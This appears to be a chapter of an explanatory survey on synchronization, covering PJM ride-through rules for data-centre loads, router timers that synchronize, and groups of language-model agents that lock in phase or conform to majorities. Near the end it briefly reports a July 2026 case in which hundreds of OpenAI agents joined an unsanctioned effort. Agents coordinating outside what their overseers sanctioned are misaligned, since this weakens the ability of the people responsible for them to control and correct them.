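The remedy under discussion in the United States is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a site to stay connected during disturbances of a given depth and length. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) covers both mechanisms. It prohibits sites from disconnecting solely because they have counted a certain number of voltage dips. A site whose equipment limits make such a scheme necessary must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds,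 enough for the sequences of 2024 and 2026. Sites must also keep drawing power indefinitely at up to 110% of normal voltage and stay connected for one second at up to 120%. After a dip, they must return to at least 90% of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

PJM filed its proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 16 November 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) gives a proposed start date of 16 January 2027. The rules would apply to sites of 50 MW or more, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such demand and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030.

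National standards are further away. In October, Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that NERC's first standards for these sites still needed approval from its board and federal regulators. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. This first phase does not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Texas already has an approved rule, but Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, note that it exempts many sites that were operating or had signed connection agreements before 14 November 2025.

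These rules move the trigger settings further from ordinary conditions but do not require them to differ. If every owner chooses the legal minimum, a seventh dip within 90 seconds could disconnect them all at once. The German 50.2 Hz limit was also a uniform rule that suited each installation. PJM's draft lets local utilities set stricter requirements, which might make the settings vary somewhat between areas, but neighbouring sites served by one utility would still share the same minimum.

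## Internet routers that began sending updates at the same moment

A router passes packets of data from one network to the next. In many networks of the 1980s and 1990s, every router ran the same routine. At regular intervals it sent its neighbours a list of the destinations it could reach, so that they stayed up to date even if an earlier message got lost. Engineers expected these messages to be spread evenly over time, since each router had its own timer and started at a random moment. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, showed how the timers could synchronize although nobody had designed them to.

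Researchers saw this in 1988 at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, where each router on a local network sent a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, all the routers were sending their messages at the same time. In 1992, the researchers sent series of a thousand test packets from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT, one packet a second, and lost at least 3% of them each time. On the route to MIT, the losses came in bursts 90 seconds apart because a group of routers in New England could not forward traffic while they processed large routing messages. That December, an audio broadcast over the internet lost 50% to 85% of its packets for several seconds every 30 seconds.

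It is less certain that synchronization caused these losses. In an earlier version of *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1993) blamed synchronized messages for the New England problem, but a year later they wrote that there was no direct evidence for this. A single router with a long message to process could also cause a gap every 90 seconds. The 1988 network is therefore the clearest real case.

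### How routers come to share a timer

Routers are coupled because each one restarts its timer only after it finishes its current work. When the timer runs out, a router prepares and sends its message, then restarts the timer. If another router's message arrives before the restart, the router processes that message too, which delays the restart. A message that arrives after the restart doesn't affect the timing, so routers influence one another only when their busy periods overlap.

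Floyd and Jacobson simulated N = 20 routers that all receive one another's messages. Each timer runs for a random time between T_p − T_r and T_p + T_r, where the average T_p is 121 seconds and the random component T_r was 0.1 seconds in the first simulations. A router takes T_c = 0.11 seconds to prepare a message or process an incoming one, a value that was roughly estimated rather than measured.

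The following example uses these values for three of the routers. All times are in seconds.

| | Router A | Router B | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer runs out, round 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Timer restarts | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Random length of the next timer | 121.04 | 120.98 | 120.95 |
| Timer runs out, round 2 | 121.26 | 121.20 | 121.36 |
| Timer restarts | 121.53 | 121.53 | 121.53 |

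In the first round, B's timer runs out while A is still busy. Each must process two messages, its own and the other's, which takes 0.22 seconds, so they restart their timers at the same instant and form a cluster. C's timer runs out after they have finished, so C restarts alone. In the second round, A and B would be busy from 121.20 to 121.42, but C's timer runs out within that time. Each router now has three messages to process, and all three restart their timers at 121.53.

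### Why large clusters grow

A cluster of i routers is busy for iT_c before any of them restarts its timer, so its cycle is longer than that of a lone router. Its next round begins when the first of its timers runs out, which makes up for a little of the delay. On average, the cluster falls behind a lone router in each round by

d = (i − 1)T_c − T_r(i − 1)/(i + 1).

With T_r = 0.1 seconds, a pair of routers falls 0.08 seconds further behind a lone router each round, and a cluster of ten falls 0.91 seconds. As a cluster falls behind, it meets routers whose timers expire later and absorbs them. Even if it did not grow, a cluster of ten would pass every lone router within about 133 rounds, or four and a half hours.

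Randomness can break a cluster up. A router escapes if its timer runs out more than T_c before any of the others, which happens in a given round with a probability of

(1 − T_c/(2T_r))^i.

This probability falls quickly as the cluster grows, because a larger cluster is more likely to contain a second router whose timer runs out early. The probability that the cluster absorbs another router is about 1 − exp(−(N − i + 1)d/T_p). The table compares the two probabilities for N = 20.

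| Cluster size | Gains a router, T_r = 0.1 s | Loses a router, T_r = 0.1 s | Gains a router, T_r = 0.3 s | Loses a router, T_r = 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 20% | 0.2% | 67% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 36% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 0.03% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 15 | 6.9% | under 0.001% | 6.1% | 4.8% |

With T_r = 0.1, clusters of up to four routers tend to shrink and larger ones tend to grow. Raising T_r to 0.3 increases the size at which clusters tend to grow to fourteen. The population therefore stays out of step until chance produces a large enough cluster, which then absorbs the rest. In one simulation with T_r = 0.1, all twenty routers were in step after about a day. In another with the same settings but different random numbers, clusters of up to five formed and broke up, and the routers were still out of step at the end.

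Randomness also helps clusters form. If T_r were zero, routers whose busy periods did not overlap at the start would never synchronize. If T_r is above zero but below half of T_c, the routers' update times drift until their busy periods overlap. The routers then stay synchronized, because their timers cannot differ by more than T_c.

### How long synchrony takes to form and to break up

Floyd and Jacobson ran longer simulations, of about 115 days of network time, with different amounts of randomness. The 1993 version gives the times for single runs.

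| Random component T_r | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 T_c | out of step | in step after 498 rounds (17 hours) |
| 1.0 T_c | out of step | in step after about 7,800 rounds (11 days) |
| 1.4 T_c | out of step | never in step |
| 2.3 T_c | in step | never broke up |
| 2.5 T_c | in step | broke up after 4,791 rounds (7 days) |
| 2.8 T_c | in step | broke up after 300 rounds (10 hours) |

When the randomness is between 1.4 and 2.3 T_c, whether the routers are synchronized depends on their history. More randomness makes clusters harder to form and easier to break up, but within this range both changes are slow enough that routers can stay synchronized or unsynchronized for months. A restart or failed link that makes all the routers send at once could therefore synchronize such a network for a long time.

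To calculate these times without simulation, Floyd and Jacobson used a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The state is the size of the largest cluster, and the two formulas above give the probabilities that this cluster grows or shrinks by one router. The model assumes that no other routers are clustered and that the largest cluster gains or loses at most one router at a time.

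The calculated times to reach full synchrony at T_r = 0.1 and to break it up at T_r = 0.3 followed the same pattern as the simulated times but were two or three times as long. The calculation overestimated the break-up time by more when there were more routers or longer processing times, because large clusters often change by several routers in one round. Floyd and Jacobson describe the analysis as explanatory rather than predictive.

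### One router too many

The same calculation gives the share of time that a network spends synchronized. This share rises from almost none to almost all at about 9 routers when T_r = 0.11 seconds, and at about 22 when T_r = 0.3 seconds. Adding one router to a network near the threshold can therefore synchronize it.

The change is so steep because an extra router makes every cluster more likely to meet another router and makes full synchrony harder to undo. According to the two formulas, adding a 22nd router at T_r = 0.3 multiplies the ratio of time in step to time out of step by roughly thirty. A network that was in step a sixth of the time would then be in step about six sevenths of the time. Because the change is so steep, an error of a factor of three in one of the calculated times moves the threshold by less than one router, although the error is larger in bigger networks.

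Whether synchrony lasts also depends on the layout of the network. In a ring, each router handles its own message and those of two neighbours, so all the cycles lengthen equally and synchrony can last. In a star with one hub and four outer routers, the hub handles five messages and each outer router handles two. If they synchronize, the hub's cycle becomes 0.33 seconds longer than the others', which soon separates them. Delay also weakens the coupling. At T_r = 0.1, if a message takes 0.04 seconds to reach the other routers, the chance that a pair separates in a given round rises from 20% to 42%. If the delay is longer than T_c, there is almost no coupling.

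Engineers can measure every quantity in the calculation before connecting the routers. Routers at the research centre Xerox PARC took about 0.3 seconds to process a message with 300 routes, or 1 millisecond per route. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that these routers would need at least a second of randomness to stay out of step. They don't report testing this figure on the PARC network, but in preliminary experiments, the researcher Win Treese found that real computers on a shared network synchronized when they ran a similar routine.

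A growing network can approach the threshold without any change to its software, because new routers raise N and new destinations lengthen the messages, which raises T_c.

### How this threshold differs from Kuramoto's

In the Kuramoto model, group size does not affect the critical coupling, because the equation divides the total influence by N. Each additional router, however, lengthens the time a synchronized group stays busy, much as each additional walker increased the coupling in the 2005 model of the Millennium Bridge. Because the routers all have the same average period, noise keeps them from synchronizing, as differences in natural frequency do in the Kuramoto model.

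The onset of synchronization is also abrupt in the routers, whereas identical Kuramoto oscillators with noise synchronize gradually. Small clusters of routers usually break up and large ones usually grow to include every router, so partial synchrony does not last.

Diversity could replace noise here too. Floyd and Jacobson mention giving each router a slightly different fixed period, but say that the consequences would need further study. Without randomness, the fastest router in a cluster leaves it only if its period is more than T_c shorter than the next shortest. For a cluster of twenty routers with evenly spaced periods to break up, the periods would therefore need a total spread of more than 19 × 0.11, or about 2.1 seconds.

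### Random timers and their costs

One remedy is to restart the timer as soon as it runs out, even if the router is busy, which removes the coupling. But nothing then separates routers that start together, so they stay together. Random timers also break up groups that formed because of a restart or a failed link. Floyd and Jacobson found that a T_r of at least ten times T_c breaks clusters up quickly under a wide range of conditions. They recommend T_r = T_p/2 as a rule for any network, which means choosing each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average.

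Standards for routers adopted this idea. The 1988 standard for the Routing Information Protocol (RIP), which sends updates every 30 seconds, already stated that routers tend to synchronize. It called for either an independent clock or a small random addition to the timer, but did not say how large the addition should be. *RIPng for IPv6* (Malkin and Minnear, 1997), which adapted the protocol for newer internet addresses, set the random offset at up to 15 seconds either way, the range that Floyd and Jacobson had recommended. *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998) set it at up to 5 seconds either way and suggested that implementers consider a larger offset in light of Floyd and Jacobson's research. By the tenfold rule, 5 seconds is enough if a router needs no more than half a second per message. Manufacturers' manuals, such as Cisco's *RIP timers* and Juniper Networks' *RIP Timers* (2023), still describe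 a small random addition to the 30-second interval.

The main drawback is that updates become less regular. A router using RIP marks a route invalid after 180 seconds without an update, which normally leaves time for six updates. If every interval happened to be 45 seconds, there would be time for only four, so fewer lost updates could make the router mark a working route invalid.

*Jitter Considerations in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks (MANETs)* (Clausen, Dearlove and Adamson, 2008) recommends only ever shortening the interval between messages, so that none are late. It covers wireless networks, where two nearby devices that transmit at once can destroy each other's messages. It advises keeping the random reduction as small as will work, preferably no more than a quarter of the interval and never more than half. With a maximum of a quarter, the average interval is an eighth shorter, so each device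 sends about 14% more messages. A device reacting to an event, such as a change among its neighbours, cannot send its message early, so the paper recommends a random delay instead. This prevents devices that noticed the same event from all transmitting at once, but the information spreads more slowly.

Random timing also helps when synchrony comes from a shared clock. Floyd and Jacobson mention users whose computers fetched a weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. Giving each computer its own fixed random delay would have spread out the requests, just as random cut-off frequencies spread out the response of German solar inverters. A single random choice is enough in such cases because the computers do not affect one another's timing. The routers synchronized even though they started at random moments, so they need a new random interval every round.

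## Language-model agents placed on a circle

Engineers could work out the coupling between routers from the routers' program before simulating a network, but a language model's response to other agents has to be measured. *Same physical state, different collective dynamics* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measures it in a setting close to the Kuramoto model, where each agent has a position on a circle and a language model decides how it moves.

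### The set-up

Each run had 17 agents and lasted 100 steps. At every step, all the agents moved at once according to the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + ω + K f.

Here x is an agent's phase, ω is its natural frequency and f is the model's choice, which is +1 to advance, 0 to stay or −1 to move back. The natural frequencies were evenly spaced from −0.05 to 0.05 radians per step, or up to about 3 degrees per step in either direction. Without coupling, the fastest agent would gain more than one and a half laps on the slowest during a run. The coupling strength K is the size of one chosen move, which was 4.6 degrees at K = 0.08 and 8.6 degrees at K = 0.15.

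The model received only the other 16 agents' positions relative to its own. It had no memory of earlier steps and no information about K, the time or its natural frequency. The prompt called for a "social correction" in response to the others' positions and did not mention synchrony. That phrase may suggest moving closer to the others, but it was the same in every condition.

This design excludes shared bias as a cause of order. If every agent preferred to advance regardless of the others, the whole population would rotate faster, but the preference would not affect how the gaps between agents change. Agents can close those gaps only by responding to one another's positions.

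### Three descriptions of the same positions

The program sorted the other agents into 24 bins of 15 degrees each and described the result in one of three ways. Two were histograms listing the share of agents in every bin, one with each bin labelled by its centre and the other by its two edges. The third, called moments, consisted of six numbers: the average cosine and sine of the relative angles, then the same averages after doubling the angles and after tripling them.

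Suppose 12 of the other agents are 37.5 degrees ahead and 4 are 97.5 degrees behind. Both histograms have 0.75 in one bin, 0.25 in another and zero in the remaining 22. The moments begin with an average cosine of 0.56 and an average sine of 0.21, which give a mean direction about 20 degrees ahead.

That average sine also determines the pull on an oscillator in the Kuramoto model. A language model given the moments could therefore imitate a Kuramoto oscillator fairly well by advancing when the average is positive and moving back when it is negative. Given a histogram, it would have to calculate the average from 24 entries.

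### Which populations locked

Ezaki and colleagues ran populations of GPT-5.4 mini and of Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models. For each coupling strength, they used the same six random starting arrangements for every description and both models. They counted a run as locked if r was at least 0.9 at the end. In the table, r is the average over the last 20 recorded steps.

| Model and description | Locked, K = 0.08 | r, K = 0.08 | Locked, K = 0.15 | r, K = 0.15 |
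|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, moments | 6 of 6 | 0.999 | 6 of 6 | 0.996 |
| GPT, bin centres | 0 of 6 | 0.73 | 0 of 6 | 0.76 |
| GPT, bin edges | 0 of 6 | 0.38 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Claude, moments | 0 of 6 | 0.60 | 0 of 6 | 0.63 |
| Claude, bin centres | 2 of 6 | 0.86 | 6 of 6 | 0.99 |
| Claude, bin edges | 5 of 6 | 0.95 | 6 of 6 | 0.99 |

At K = 0.15, every GPT population locked when the description used moments, and none did when it used histograms. The Claude results were the reverse. Each comparison used only six starting arrangements, but all six agreed. The GPT runs with moments stayed above 0.9 for at least the last 68 recorded steps, so they had locked within about the first third of the run.

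r underestimates the order in the GPT populations that read bin edges, because some of them formed two groups on opposite sides of the circle, which cancel each other in r. Doubling every phase before calculating the order parameter reveals such groups, because phases half a cycle apart then coincide. For bin edges, the resulting parameter, r₂, exceeded r by an average of 0.13 at K = 0.08 and 0.21 at K = 0.15. For moments, the two were nearly equal, as expected for a single group.

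At K = 0, the agents' choices had no effect on their movement. The three descriptions still led to different choices, but the populations moved identically, which confirms that the differences in order came from the choices. At K = −0.15, tested only with GPT, choosing to advance moved an agent backwards. Order stayed low with all three descriptions, although the agents chose to move at almost every step. With moments, the average choice was −0.335, so the population drifted forward by 0.05 radians per step, as fast as the fastest agent would have moved alone.

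### Response curves

To find out why the populations behaved differently, Ezaki and colleagues measured how a single agent responds, much as Kiss's group had done with single electrodes. They placed 240 artificial agents in one cluster, moved the cluster to 36 positions around the circle, and asked the model for 48 choices at each position. They repeated this for five degrees of clustering, from loose (r of about 0.70) to tight (about 0.96). The average choice g depends on the angle δ from the agent to the cluster, and they fitted it with

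g(δ) = a₀ + a₁ sin δ + b₁ cos δ + terms that repeat two or more times around the circle.

In the Kuramoto model, only a₁ is nonzero. When a₁ is positive, agents tend to move towards the cluster, so the population should synchronize if K is large enough for its spread of frequencies.

The GPT curves were at least roughly consistent with the outcomes. With moments, the agent always moved towards the cluster. With bin edges, the response to a tight cluster mostly repeated twice around the circle, which can keep two groups in place on opposite sides. With bin centres, a₁ was positive for loose clusters and negative for tight ones, so agents should approach a loose group, retreat from a tight one and stall at partial order. These populations did stall, at an r of about 0.75.

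For Claude, a₁ was positive with all three descriptions. With the histograms it was between 1.23 and 1.28, close to the value of 4/π (1.27) for an agent that always takes a full step towards the cluster. With moments it was between 0.94 and 1.03, but none of those populations locked.

The curve for moments also had a large cosine term. Its coefficient b₁ was about 0.77 for the tightest cluster, so the agent was more likely to advance when the others were close, whether slightly ahead or slightly behind. Combining the sine and cosine terms gives a sine curve shifted by about 38 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for bin centres and 14 for bin edges. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain the failure to lock, but they have not tested this.

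Kuramoto oscillators would still synchronize if their response curve were only shifted. With a smooth sine curve, an oscillator slightly behind the group still advances a little more than one slightly ahead, which closes the gap. Claude's choices were closer to a switch between full steps in one direction and full steps in the other. If the switch is at 38 degrees, all the agents in a tight group advance at full speed, including those slightly in front. A naturally slow agent then falls behind and cannot catch up, because it is already advancing as fast as the rules allow. This would leave the population partly ordered, as in the experiment. However, the measured curves describe a response to one neat cluster, and a real population passes through many other arrangements.

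### The text description is part of the coupling

The response curves used artificial arrangements, so for a more direct comparison Ezaki and colleagues took 48 arrangements from the GPT populations. They described each one in all three ways and collected 32 choices per description. They measured the difference between two sets of choices on a scale from 0, if each option was chosen as often in one set as in the other, to 1, if no option appeared in both. The average difference between descriptions was 0.34, compared with 0.09 when the same question was asked again in a separate batch. Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash also responded differently to different descriptions of the same arrangement.

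Moments leave out some of the detail in a histogram, so part of the effect could come from missing information. Missing information cannot explain the difference of 0.29 between the two histograms, which contain the same 24 shares. In another test, GPT received identical moments in three layouts. Turning the list into a table changed the choices by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.07 for a repeated question, and in 27 of the 48 arrangements it changed nothing. Adding several lines of irrelevant text, with an instruction to ignore them, changed the choices by 0.41, more than the average difference between moments and histograms.

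Prompt length does not seem to be the reason. Shortening the histogram brought its length closer to that of the moments prompt, but moved GPT's answers further from those it gave to the moments prompt. Among four versions of the histogram, removing the bin centres changed the choices more than removing the bin numbers, though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results. They tested the layouts only on single responses, so we don't know whether a few irrelevant lines could stop a population from locking.

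The strength and even the direction of the coupling between these agents therefore depend on the model and the wording of its input as well as on K. In the Kuramoto model, the interaction function is fixed and K only scales it. For these agents, each combination of model and description has its own function, and for GPT with bin centres that function changes as the agents move closer together. A developer who replaces the model or reformats its input data could move a population from disorder to synchrony without changing any explicit coupling setting.

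### Predicting a population from single agents

One run of 17 agents takes 1,700 calls to a language model. Ezaki and colleagues tried to replace these calls with small statistical models, called surrogates, that calculate the probability of each choice from the other agents' positions. With a working surrogate, they could simulate hundreds of coupling strengths to locate a threshold.

They fitted one surrogate for each description, using GPT's responses to artificial arrangements. All three did reasonably well on held-out artificial arrangements, but interacting populations produce different ones. For bin centres, GPT tended to stay in the real arrangements, though it had usually moved in the most similar artificial ones. For bin edges, only about 5% of the 1,430 arrangements checked had similar examples with consistent responses. The researchers stopped work on both surrogates before trying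 to predict a population.

The surrogate for moments was the closest the study came to predicting collective order from individual measurements. Its first version gave the agents a 4% to 24% chance of staying in some situations where GPT always moved. The researchers corrected this with data from real populations of interacting agents, so measurements of isolated agents had not been enough. They then compared both versions with 44 new GPT runs at other coupling strengths, with 9 or 17 agents. The revised version was better on average, but its error in the final r was only 0.013 lower, and it fitted some runs worse than the first version did.

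Such measurements were enough for a different task in an experiment with newer models. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, arranged 81 agents in a grid and asked each to choose one of three roles so that no two neighbours had the same role. The agents could also roll a weighted die. Wang first measured how often a single agent would leave a position where any change would at first make things worse for it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 21 of 96 trials, while GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did.

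A simulation based on these rates gave Claude a 94% chance of removing all conflicts within 40 rounds and the other models at most an 8% chance. In the real grids, Claude succeeded after 22 and 34 rounds, while the others still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40. The simulation correctly predicted which model would succeed, but it did not predict the coupling strength at which order begins. Wang's agents were also trying to differ from their neighbours rather than synchronize with them.

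### Why the experiment did not measure a critical coupling

The main comparison used two positive values of the coupling strength K, one set of natural frequencies, one population size and one setting for the randomness of the models' answers. The researchers would have had to raise K in small steps from zero to locate a threshold, and repeat this with wider and narrower spreads of natural frequency to test whether diversity determines it.

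Under the update rule, all 17 agents can stay together indefinitely only if K is at least 0.05, because the fastest and slowest differ by 0.1 radians per step and their choices can change that difference by at most 2K. This limit depends only on the two most extreme natural frequencies, as does the condition for keeping every generator on a grid in step. GPT populations with moments did lock at K = 0.08, so the lowest coupling at which they can fully lock is probably between 0.05 and 0.08. Claude populations with bin centres locked in 2 of 6 runs at K = 0.08 and in all 6 at K = 0.15. A threshold may lie between those two values, or 100 steps may have been too few at the weaker coupling.

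GPT agents that read moments may not have a threshold like the one in the Kuramoto model. In that model, the pull on each oscillator is weak while the population is disordered, but GPT can respond strongly to a small imbalance. When Ezaki and colleagues showed it two opposite groups of eight agents, it moved in at most 6% of cases, compared with 99% for groups of nine and seven.

If agents always took a full step towards the average position of the others, however slight the order, any agent whose natural frequency was smaller than K could keep up with that position. In a large population with evenly spread frequencies, r would rise from zero in proportion to K and reach 1 at K = 0.05. Diversity would still determine how much coupling full synchrony required, but no amount of diversity would keep the population completely disordered. Runs at couplings below 0.05 could test this prediction.

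### Assuming Kuramoto's equations

Mitra (2025), in *Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems*, instead describes AI agents with the Kuramoto equations from the start. An agent's phase represents its progress on a task, its natural frequency its processing speed, and its amplitude its workload or influence. The coupling represents communication between agents, and agents with larger amplitudes affect the others more strongly. Mitra simulated 10 oscillators that all influence one another and 81 in a hierarchical network, and order increased with coupling in both cases.

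The simulations used no language model, so they confirm a property of the equations but provide no evidence about AI agents. Applying the equations to tasks is also doubtful. Phase returns to its starting point after each cycle, whereas progress on a task does not. Mitra interprets an order parameter of 1 as completion of the task, but agents all stuck at the same point would also be perfectly synchronized. The order parameter can also exceed 1 because it includes the amplitudes. Under the equations, with the settings for 10 agents, synchronized agents have an amplitude of about 2.4, so the order parameter is also about 2.4.

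Mitra proposes using the model to decide how many agents a company should run and how to connect them. This would require measuring the coupling strength of real agents, and the circle experiment suggests that one number would not be enough. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) and *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, measure coupling between agents in opinion tasks.

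### A threshold calculated for two copies

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) is unusual in calculating a critical coupling for copies of a language model and then testing it. Jones fed the average of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, back to the model as input, instead of a single word drawn at random. This removes the random choice, but at some settings the feedback loop is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference between two runs grows until they have nothing in common.

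Jones coupled two identical copies by replacing a fraction c of each one's output with the other's. If a small difference between the copies grows by a factor of e^λ per step on average, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2c, the two effects balance at

c* = (1 − e^(−λ))/2.

The growth rate λ comes from a single copy running alone, so this is a genuine prediction. Unlike identical Kuramoto oscillators, these copies need a minimum amount of coupling to synchronize even without noise, because chaos drives them apart.

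| Growth rate λ | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.13–0.14 |
| 0.437 | 0.177 | 0.19–0.20 |

The observed values come from copies that started close together and ran for 3,000 steps. Copies counted as synchronized if they differed by less than one part in a million. The prediction was accurate in the first case, clearly too low in the second and slightly low in the third. The formula uses the average rate at which differences grow, but a chaotic loop can pass through stretches where they grow faster, which may separate copies that had almost merged. Stricter definitions of synchrony or different starting points also changed the observed thresholds.

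Jones ran these tests on copies of a model with only half a billion parameters. The copies exchanged lists of numbers, which the program mixed in a known proportion. Agents that read text have no such fixed proportion, so their coupling would have to be measured first.

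## Groups of language models that settle on one answer

The agents on the circle adjusted a phase, but language models must often choose between fixed answers. Agreement, measured by the average choice m, then replaces synchrony, and the theory of the magnet applies more directly than Kuramoto's.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of agents that all run on the same model. Each agent supports one of two meaningless options, k or z. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, with random names and the option each supports. The prompt calls the others friends and asks which option the agent wants to support, without asking it to agree with them. The agent has no memory and cannot see its own earlier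 choice. A round has as many steps as there are agents, so each agent chooses once per round on average.

Most models slightly favour one letter, so the researchers swapped the letters at random during a run to cancel this preference. The method failed for the options "yes" and "no", because the preference for "yes" was too strong.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous within ten rounds in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first option at each value of m. For nine of the ten models, the results lay close to a single curve,

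P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The parameter β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random. If the list shows a 60–40 majority, an agent with β = 1 joins it about 60% of the time, and an agent with β = 3 about 77% of the time. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to choose against small majorities.

One number is enough here because the agents have no memory and respond only to the current split. But as on the circle, their response can depend on the prompt's wording. Llama 3 70B's curve was very different with two of the five prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed.

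### From a small majority to unanimity

The average choice of agents who see a majority m is tanh(βm), so the group settles where

m = tanh(βm).

This is the magnet's equation with β in place of K and no outside influence, so the threshold is β = 1. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so m changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m per round. A small majority therefore takes about seven rounds to double at β = 1.1 and about a third of a round at β = 3.

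| Majority force β | Order m | Minority in a group of 50 | Minority in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | about half | about half |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 12 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | under 0.1 | 0.9 |

Order therefore begins gradually at β = 1, but unanimity requires a stronger force. Even in a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then produces about N e^(−2β) dissenting choices per round, which is less than one if

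β > ½ ln N.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same condition from the size of the fluctuations in m. The required force is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the required force, the time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, unanimity depends on a rare fluctuation, and the average wait grows exponentially with N.

### Critical group sizes

For most of these models, β fell as the group grew, while the force needed for unanimity rose. The critical group size, where the two are equal, was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required force at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

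Larger groups would stop reaching unanimity even if β stayed constant, because the condition gives a maximum size of e^(2β). Small differences in β therefore produce large differences in maximum size: a β of 1.7 is enough for 30 agents, and a β of 3.5 is enough for about 1,100. This may explain why the critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, if β rises steadily with that score. The relation is loose, however, as GPT-4o's critical size was less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, although the version of GPT-4o tested was a month newer.

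De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. Unanimity ends at the critical size, but a larger group can still be very one-sided. At Llama's critical size, the equation predicts that about 96% of the agents will be on the same side. The size at which β falls below 1 and the majority disappears is more important for the question of lockstep. The researchers stopped enlarging a model's groups once its β was clearly below 1, so some models reached that point.

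The reason the force weakens is unclear. To test whether the models were losing count of long lists, the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which barely followed majorities, answered correctly 97% of the time for 201 letters. With 501 letters and a nearly even split, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the prompt matters. Even a model that can count may not do so when asked what it supports.

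The weakening may also be limited to older models. A 2026 follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured three newer models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly with group size. The agents' own preferences weakened, possibly because a longer list takes up more of the prompt.

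These agents had nothing to gain or lose by agreeing. Goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier, De Marzo said in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan 2026). In an unplanned case in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unsanctioned effort, hundreds of them within hours. These counts and the rough time course come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), which summarizes an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research.

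### Groups that stay on the answer they would not have chosen

Real questions rarely have two equally attractive answers. The follow-up tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and added a preference h to the curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

An agent is undecided when the margin against its preferred answer equals h. If h = 0.2, this happens when 60% of the others support the opposite answer.

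A group that starts evenly split moves towards the preferred answer. If it starts with a large majority on the other side, it may stay there. For this to be possible, β must be above 1 and the preference must be weaker than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This limit is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. Below it, the group has two stable states, and its history determines which one it is in.

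De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit on 20 pairs of positions per model. They started groups of 50 with 95% of the agents on the side opposite to their preference and ran each case ten times. The formula correctly identified the pairs for which the groups stayed on that side and those for which they returned to the preferred one. The threshold was calculated from the response of individual agents and then observed in populations, although it concerns whether a majority persists rather than how it first appears.

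For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 pairs were below the limit, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Changing the introduction to the prompt altered β and h somewhat, which can move a pair across the limit. The groups also showed hysteresis. As the number and side of added agents with fixed opinions gradually changed, the other agents switched abruptly, at different points depending on the direction of the change.

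### Debates that strengthen a bias

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Developers use this method to improve accuracy, but it can also strengthen a bias. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes such a group with

m_new = tanh[(λzm + h)/T] + noise.

Here z is the number of other agents that each one reads, λ is its conformity, h is its initial bias, and T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The combination λz/T takes the place of β, so collective order should appear when

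λz/T > 1.

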